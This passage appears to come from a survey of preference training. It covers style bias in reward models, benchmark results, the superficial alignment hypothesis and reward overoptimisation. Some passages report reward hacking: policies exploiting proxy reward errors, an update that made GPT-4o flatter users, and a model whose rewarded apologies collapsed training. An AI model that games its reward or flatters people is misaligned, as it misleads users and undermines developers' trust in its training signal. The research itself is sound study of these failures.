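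The model with the best overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, the last below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its Hard scores were lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%), where errors are hardest to see. This again resembles the worked example, in which style decides the outcome when the reward model can't detect the error.

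The paper's abstract presents 46.6% as the level of state-of-the-art models, but it is one model's score, and others did better on Hard. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward reached 56.1%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct reached 69.4%, but only 57.5% on Easy, so it seems to have been biased the other way, towards short, plain answers. Shinoda and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested a crude length adjustment on FsfairX, which raised its Hard score from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its Easy score from 88.4% to 59.6% and hardly changed its overall score. A high Hard score is therefore a good sign only if the Easy score stays high too.

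RM-Bench also counts the correct answer as the better one in every comparison. In chat, the short answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) and the detailed ones at least 350, so a user might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small error over a short correct one. The comparisons between plain text and Markdown are fairer, because GPT-4o was told to remove the formatting without changing the content.

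### Whether newer reward models do better

The best newer reward models have narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard considerably, but have not closed it.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
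| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.8 | 70.1 | 21.8 |

INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters and led RewardBench in late 2025. But in tests by Shinoda and colleagues, its gap was almost as wide as that of the much smaller 2024 Skywork model.

The last row comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. The Normal score is calculated from the overall average of 82.6. For part of the data, human annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before choosing. Language models then labelled far more pairs, using the human choices as a guide. Even the smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on Hard, so the gain probably comes more from the data or the newer Qwen3 base models than from size.

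Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that their best 8-billion-parameter model, which is not the Qwen3 one, beats all earlier open reward models on every benchmark they used. The highest earlier overall score they list for RM-Bench is 83.9%, from a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the series as state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias.

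Small differences between papers mean little, because test set-ups vary. FsfairX scored 43.3% on Hard in the original RM-Bench results but 49.8% in the tests by Shinoda and colleagues. The rise from 46.6% to 70.1% is too large for differences in set-up to explain easily.

Results on real user votes are less encouraging. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected Chatbot Arena pairs in which style favored the answer the user rejected. Five reward models agreed with the user in only 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model had the best RM-Bench Hard score of the five, at 60.0%, but agreed with users in just 22.9% of the Arena pairs. The test is harsh because it keeps only votes that go against style, and some of those votes may be careless. Still, a model that mainly judged content should not fall so far below 50%.

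A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training either. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three other benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's performance collapsed.

### Bias from raters and bias from the reward model

A reward model can inherit a preference for style from the raters or develop one during training. The preference for structure looks inherited. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people shared it when comparing answers that had been altered in a way meant to change only their structure. In a sample of the training data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured.

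Jargon is more complicated because the answer with jargon won 54.4% of such pairs in the training data, though the crowd workers in the experiment mostly rejected it. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is closer to the training data than to the crowd workers' choices. The models' apparent exaggeration may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two groups of raters, or between jargon in natural answers and jargon that GPT-4o added on request.

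The preference for length looks more like something the models added. Length correlated with raters' choices about as much in the training sample as in the experiment, where people usually rejected the longer version. So the labels in that sample don't explain why the models favoured length. The models may have scored longer answers higher because of features that often accompany length, such as lists, but the study doesn't test this.

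The same preference pairs can produce quite different tastes, depending on how much each pair counts in training. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the same Skywork data and got 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. When they gave some pairs more weight and others less, without adding any, Hard rose by 14.2 points and Easy fell by 14.0.

The language model a reward model is built on also affects its preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used identical data to train reward models built on two families of base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and found lasting differences in the values they favoured. Earlier work had compared how two reward models from a single developer, also trained on the same data, scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma version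 gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

Those experiments measured words about values, so they are only weak evidence about style. When Christian and colleagues compared the underlying Gemma and Llama chat models on the same question, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the Markdown marker for bold text, ahead of "Love".

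## How much of the gain from training is length and format

When a reward model's score depends on both quality and style, training can raise the score by changing either. How much each changes depends on how much it already varies among the language model's answers.

### Why style tends to move first

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reward is the sum of a quality score and a style score. Across the reference model's answers to a prompt, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for quality and 1 for style, so style causes more of the variation in reward.

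The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). Because the reward is a sum, the multiplier splits into exp(quality / β) and exp(style / β), and each acts on its own score. Multiplying a normal distribution in this way keeps its spread the same and raises its average by the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by β:

rise in quality = 0.5² / β = 0.25 / β

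rise in style = 1² / β = 1 / β

Style accounts for 1 / 1.25 = 80% of the gain in reward, even though a point of quality adds as much reward as a point of style. The reference model writes a fair number of answers with a high style score and very few with an equally high quality score, so reweighting its answers mostly raises the style score.

Real style can't keep rising. An answer has a maximum length, and once every paragraph is a list there is nothing left to format. To include this in the illustration, suppose the reference model never writes an answer that scores above 2 on style. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation:

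| β | Rise in quality | Rise in style | Style's share of the gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 46% |
| 0.125 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 18% |

From the start of training to β = 1, the reward rises by 1.02 points per unit of 1/β. From β = 0.25 to β = 0.125, it rises by only 0.30 points per unit, because style has almost stopped changing while quality keeps improving at the same rate.

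In real answers, quality has limits too, and it often goes together with style. But if returns diminish because the gains from style run out, as in the illustration, the reward should flatten while correctness keeps improving. Hou and colleagues saw the opposite, with a reward that kept rising while benchmark scores flattened.

The formula gives the optimum for each β, but changes within a training run may happen in a different order. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. He uses it to explain an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings outweighed the main rewards and made the model flatter people.

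The main experiments compare models only before and after preference training, so they can show how much of the gain is style but not when it occurred. A direct test of timing would measure style and correctness repeatedly during a single training run.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain comes from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preference data:

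- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, with human labels.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, under prompts designed to make one more helpful than the other.

The researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared the average rewards within each band. Averaging the differences across bands, with more weight on bands that contain more answers, gives the part of the gain that length doesn't explain.

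| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain that length doesn't explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack differs because its answers were already close to the length limit, though technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. The first explanation matches the illustration, in which more of the gain comes from quality once style can't improve further.

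The comparison is weaker on WebGPT and Stack, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. A second comparison therefore used a KL penalty three times as strong, which held WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain that length didn't explain was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The stronger penalty also cut WebGPT's total gain from 0.82 to 0.20, so its larger unexplained share was still a very small gain.

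Longer answers can also have more substance. In one published WebGPT example, the question is which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and added a long explanation.

In a Stack example, a user asks how to detect an unplugged power cord in Symbian, an old operating system for phones. Before PPO, the model gave little more than a few links. Afterwards, it gave a numbered answer with bold text and code, but it described Android. The length bands can't distinguish these two cases, because they count any gain that comes with extra words as a gain from length.

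### Training on length alone

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer hits the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An even simpler approach was also tested, which skips PPO, draws eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest.

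AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated annotators, which run on OpenAI models, compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
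| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the first two rows are effectively the same. A reward that didn't depend on content did as well as one trained on preference data.

Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the gain from length-only PPO. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training on length must have changed something else that the judges liked.

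Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible. A model can reach a length target by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages repetitive text because it is very unlike what the SFT model writes, so the model has to add more description instead. The win rates without the penalty fit this explanation on RLCD and perhaps on WebGPT, but not on Stack, where removing the penalty made almost no difference.

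In the experiment, those reward models added almost nothing that the judges valued beyond what a length target could achieve. This is strong evidence that the reward models worked poorly, but weaker evidence that the gain had no real value, because some of the added description may have been useful.

### What balancing the data did

Longer answers tended to get higher scores from the reward models. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

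Singhal and colleagues tried to remove this link by balancing the preference data. If pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded some of the first kind until the numbers matched. They did the same for other differences in length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
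| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, since length does help predict which answer people chose. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was hardly better than guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation with length barely fell, so the model's preference for length came from something other than longer answers winning more often.

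The best result was on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. These answers beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The judges preferred the shorter answers even though they may favour length, so this gain is hard to attribute to style. On RLCD, the same method won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

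To see why length was so easy to learn, the researchers tracked reward models' predictions for each preference pair over several passes of training. For most pairs, the predictions stayed close to 50/50. When a model became confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The models seem to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs, and to have learned very little from the rest.

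These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, but the best later reward models are much less biased by length. The share of the gain that comes from length could be quite different in a current model.

### Other reasons for longer answers

Answers can also get longer when the reward ignores length. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) analyses GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a program marks each as right or wrong, and GRPO gives each answer credit or blame relative to the group's average.

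GRPO then divides that credit or penalty equally among the answer's tokens. If a wrong answer's total penalty is 1, each token is penalized 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Short correct answers also get more credit per token than long ones, so the overall effect on length depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers.

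DeepSeek attributed the growing length of R1's answers to reflection and self-checking, but Samineni and colleagues argue that the main cause is dividing credit evenly among an answer's tokens. If they are right, longer answers after training do not by themselves show that raters or reward models favour length.

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments with PPO, though, the reward model probably did cause the longer answers. When they trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, its scores tended to fall as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO with that reward model didn't make answers longer.

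As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, the right length depends on what the reader wants. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could answer.

Some of the length does look like habit, because models still wrote too much when the prompt set a word limit. The same paper added limits to about 800 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo exceeded them almost half the time. The limits were tight, however, since each matched the length of the shortest answer three leading models had given without a limit.

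### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis extends the argument about length to everything that post-training teaches. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*, where they turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 example answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, and alignment only teaches them which formats to use with people. *LIMA*'s evidence comes from training on example answers, so it bears only indirectly on preference training.

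Lin and colleagues (2024) compared a pretrained model with its aligned version, word by word, to see which next word each would choose. The two models mostly agreed, and where they differed, the words were largely stylistic, such as connectives and safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues also got a pretrained model to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt, without further training.

Counting changed words can understate a change in substance, since one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. The pretrained model in this comparison was also continuing text that the aligned model had started, so it didn't have to find the right approach by itself.

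Lambert's SFT and DPO answers differ in the same way across three pairs of models and 16 prompts. DPO tended to keep the facts and rearrange them. That partly supports the hypothesis, but Lambert regards the clearer layout as a real benefit. He also notes that the Olmo 3 project, like Tülu 3, reports gains in skills from its preference stage.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis by changing only a model's output layer, which converts its internal state into probabilities for the next word. They defined whatever this change could achieve as superficial. It was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the modified model still did worse than the fully aligned one on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They concluded that alignment is not entirely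 superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues dispute that reasoning. They see no reason why a superficial change must be in the output layer, and they found other small changes that improved performance in mathematics much more. They measure superficiality by the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a given score. That length excludes the model's own weights but includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights that the program adds.

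By this measure, large improvements can need very little information. The pretrained models tested got between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school mathematics problems right. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.

That result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that adding little information is different from changing only style. The added information was tiny and the ability must have come mostly from pretraining, yet the gain was in correct answers. Post-training could therefore be superficial in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense and still greatly improve the substance of a model's answers.

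Post-training also raised the models' best scores. With the best program found, the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4% on the mathematics test, and the post-trained version scored 82.8%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. But the post-training data included training material for both tests, and post-training has several stages, so these figures don't show how much the preference stage contributed.

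Lambert and Raghavendra et al. both object that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a handful of training examples. Vergara-Browne et al. accept this, and their definition accounts for it because a higher score can require a longer program. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much improvement still counts as superficial, and Vergara-Browne et al. decline to set a threshold.

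### Tracing a habit to its source

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use much more often than models without it. When people compared texts, they preferred those that contained many of these words. The study treats this as evidence that human feedback is at least part of the cause of the overuse, but it does not establish whether the preference comes from who the raters were or from the task they were doing.

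*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation from single words to the construction "not X but Y". The paper presents this as an inference, because its measurements don't compare models before and after alignment.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-processing papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, more than a sevenfold increase. GPT-6-sol used it about twice per 1,000 words when drafting papers from real titles and abstracts.

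In two preference datasets labelled by humans, raters favored responses that contained the phrase. After a correction for length, the phrase multiplied the odds that raters would choose a response by 1.37 in one dataset and 1.24 in the other. Between two otherwise evenly matched responses, the one with the phrase would therefore win about 58% or 55% of the time. The figure was 52% in the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o labelled, and there was no effect in UltraFeedback.

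Four Skywork-V2 reward models favoured the phrase "rather than" more consistently. Zamaraeva and colleagues deleted the "rather than" clause from 424 sentences taken from papers, and the models scored the original higher in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of that was a preference for more text, so the researchers also replaced the clause with a neutral one of the same length. The original still scored higher 67% to 71% of the time.

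The evidence so far suggests that preference training created the habit, but the most direct test doesn't support this. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write papers from 2019 and 2026 titles. With 2019 titles, it used the phrase 0.04 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.09 times after DPO and 0.04 times at the end of training. With 2026 titles, the rate fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 at the end. These rates are based on small counts.

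Only newer commercial models used "rather than" heavily, and their preference data are private, so Zamaraeva and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. They suggest that raters reward a single "rather than" because it can make a response seem careful. A rater who sees two responses at a time can't penalise the phrase for becoming annoying when it recurs throughout a long text.

OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, and it traced a stranger habit much further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

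In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI doesn't say whether human preferences shaped that reward, so the case shows only that a reward can create a verbal habit, not that raters wanted it.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where it was rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training in answers without that prompt. Some of the models' answers then became SFT data for later models, and OpenAI found many examples with the creature words in the data for GPT-5.5.

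This recycling makes it harder to measure style's share of the gain by comparing a model before and after preference training. If the model's SFT data came from a model that had already been through preference training, some of the style will already be there before the comparison begins, and the comparison won't count that part.

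## Why returns shrink and can turn negative

Gains from preference training would shrink even if the reward measured quality perfectly, because the better an answer is, the less often the reference model writes it. Real rewards also contain errors, and training can make answers worse by exploiting those errors. Win rates can also make gains appear to shrink, since they flatten near 100% even when a model keeps improving at the same pace.

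### Shrinking gains from a perfect reward

Suppose the reward equals quality, and quality is normally distributed across the reference model's answers with a standard deviation of σ. As in the earlier illustration, the optimal policy raises the average by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their averages, divided by 2σ². Solving for the gain gives a square-root law:

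gain = σ × √(2 × KL divergence)

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times as much movement away from the reference model. With σ = 1, the first point of gain takes 0.5 nats, the second a further 1.5 and the third a further 2.5. Answers quickly become rarer as they get better. In a normal distribution, about one answer in 6 is at least one standard deviation above average, one in 44 is at least two above, and one in 740 is at least three above.

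Best-of-n sampling runs into the same problem without any training. The reference model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Stiennon and colleagues calculated how far this moves the output from the reference model:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table below gives the results for normally distributed rewards. The last column shows the largest gain the square-root law allows at the same KL divergence.

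| Answers drawn (n) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 3.02 |

Each row needs four times as many answers as the one before, yet the extra gain falls from 0.74 to 0.57 to 0.49.

Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no training method can beat the square-root law as long as extreme rewards are no more common than in a normal distribution. The limit would be higher for a reference model that gave more varied answers (a larger σ) or produced outstanding answers unusually often.

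Mroueh also showed that the KL formula for best-of-n is in general only an upper bound. It can be far too high for a model with few distinct answers, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For example, if the highest-scoring answer makes up 10% of a model's output, even unlimited sampling can only pick that answer every time, a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula passes 2.3 nats at about 27 samples and keeps rising.

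Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the exact gain for any distribution of rewards in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The gain equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the reference model and the new policy, one in each direction. They present this as a correction to the square-root law, but when rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to that law.

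They also compared real methods with the exact limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Trained models may therefore gain noticeably less than the table suggests for the same KL divergence. Better algorithms could still help, but they couldn't remove the underlying slowdown.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

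Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testing this on a reward model takes many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. It treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies.

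The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at the start, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they then tested the one for best-of-n on larger values of n. They had chosen it using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

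The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n:

a − 2 × b × d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning:

a − b − b × log d = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × exp(a/b − 1)

Because d is a square root, a quarter of the KL divergence means half of d. Putting d = a/(4b) into the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 3a²/(16b), which is three quarters of the peak gain. The last quarter of the gain therefore uses up three quarters of the KL divergence. The same calculation at other points gives these shares of the peak gain:

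| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

The top figure for reinforcement learning is the least reliable, since Gao and colleagues think their formula fails very close to the starting point.

The difference is even larger when measured in numbers of answers. If best-of-n peaked at 6 nats, reaching the peak would take about 1,100 answers per prompt, but getting three quarters of the gain would take only about 11. A developer who stops well before the peak gives up little quality and avoids most of the risk of overshooting.

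Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the reward would slow the gains but not reverse them. If a proxy's score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, part of each gain in score is noise, as part was style in the earlier illustration, but quality still rises with every step.

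Returns turn negative only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the proxy is trained on ordinary answers, while an optimised policy produces unusual ones. Their example is a proxy that has learned to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra words stop helping. They had seen optimised models produce very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

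Theoretical results also give reason for caution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss from using a flawed reward grows as the reward's errors get larger or the KL penalty gets weaker. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a proof that best-of-n overoptimises at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers, for which a rise followed by a fall is inevitable.

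The benefit of the KL penalty is less clear. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* suggests that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, though, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

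Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model should help more, because the new data cover the kinds of answers the policy now writes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. Each extra round therefore adds less. In units of b × d, the second adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Gains also diminished after three rounds in a small experiment by Wolf and colleagues, which roughly fits this pattern.

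### The same curve in DPO

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same kind of pairs but use different loss functions. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

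Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. With a weak penalty, models did best after a quarter of the training pairs and got worse during the rest of the first pass.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as his formula, so the results don't show which of Gao's two shapes is better.

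Rafailov and colleagues think the cause is that preference pairs constrain the policy too little, just as they constrain reward models too little. Some policies that fit the pairs well also give high probability to answers that no rater has judged.

### Tests with people and with newer models

Tests with human raters have confirmed the rise and fall, though only with older models. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, also collected real preferences from 16 crowd workers and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It tested PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. As the proxy reward increased, the model's win rate as judged by people rose to a peak and then dropped, as it had for summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

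The drop disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. With this judge, best-of-1,024 scored much higher than PPO, whereas people rated PPO higher. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse, and adding random errors to simulated labels did seem to bring overoptimisation back. A developer who relies on one consistent AI judge could therefore train well past the point where people would notice a decline.

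*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cheaper check. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score it. The training score rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence, as the square-root law predicts. The two scores eventually diverged, which Lambert puts at around 150,000 training samples. Both preference models learned from similar data and may have shared some errors, so real quality could have stalled before the scores diverged.

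*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia stood in for human judges, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers took prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled up to 8,192 answers to each.

Their theory adds a limit to the square-root law. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation can't bring a reliable gain, because the data don't contain enough information to tell which of the remaining answers is best. Their measurements of the highest gold score for each amount of data fit this prediction well. But they selected among existing answers instead of training a policy, and no human rated the results. None of these tests combined human raters with a current model.

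Recent training runs can still go badly wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Because apologies were rewarded, the policy produced more and more of them, and training collapsed.

### Why win rates flatten

As a model's lead grows, equal gains in score add less to its win rate. In the Bradley-Terry figures given earlier, three equal steps in score raise the win rate from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%.

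A small increase in a model's score raises its win rate, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same increase raises the win rate only about a fifth as much at 95%.

The compression adds to the square-root law. If σ is one point of score, moving from a 50% to a 73% win rate costs 0.5 nats, while moving from 88% to 95% costs 2.5 nats. The first step brings 46 percentage points per nat and the second about 3. (This treats every answer as average. Real answers vary, which pulls win rates toward 50%.)

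A developer can undo the compression by converting win rates back into scores:

score lead = log(p / (1 − p))

In *AlpacaFarm*'s human ratings, the pretrained model won 6.5% of comparisons against a fixed OpenAI model, the SFT model 44.3% and the PPO model 55.1%. SFT added 38 percentage points and PPO 11, so SFT seems to have helped about three and a half times as much. When the win rates are converted to log-odds scores, SFT added 2.44 points and PPO 0.43, a ratio of more than five to one. Win rates are compressed near 0% as well as near 100%, so here they made PPO's gain look larger relative to SFT's than it was.

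A higher score always means a higher win rate, so compression can't turn an improvement into a decline. When win rates fall, as they did in the DPO experiments, the answers really have become less popular with the judge. Comparing each new model with its predecessor, or with a stronger opponent, keeps win rates closer to 50%, where they are most sensitive to changes in score.

### Which causes involve style

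The square-root law applies to any reward, whether or not it includes style. In the earlier illustration, quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 and style a standard deviation of 1, which gives their sum a standard deviation of 1.12. Optimizing this combined reward to a KL divergence of 2 nats raises it by 2.24 points, but only 0.45 of those points are quality. If the reward measured quality alone, the same divergence would raise quality by 1 point, though doubling that gain would still take four times the divergence. Win-rate compression would also remain, because it comes from the formula that links scores to choices.

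Style can contribute to overoptimisation, as the apologies did, but several results suggest that it isn't the only cause. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so if it scored lists too highly, using lists would also raise the final scores. The decline therefore can't have come from the gold model's own bias toward style, although the smaller proxies may have exaggerated that bias.

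Stiennon and colleagues also optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE has no learned bias toward a confident tone or a tidy layout, but summary quality still peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

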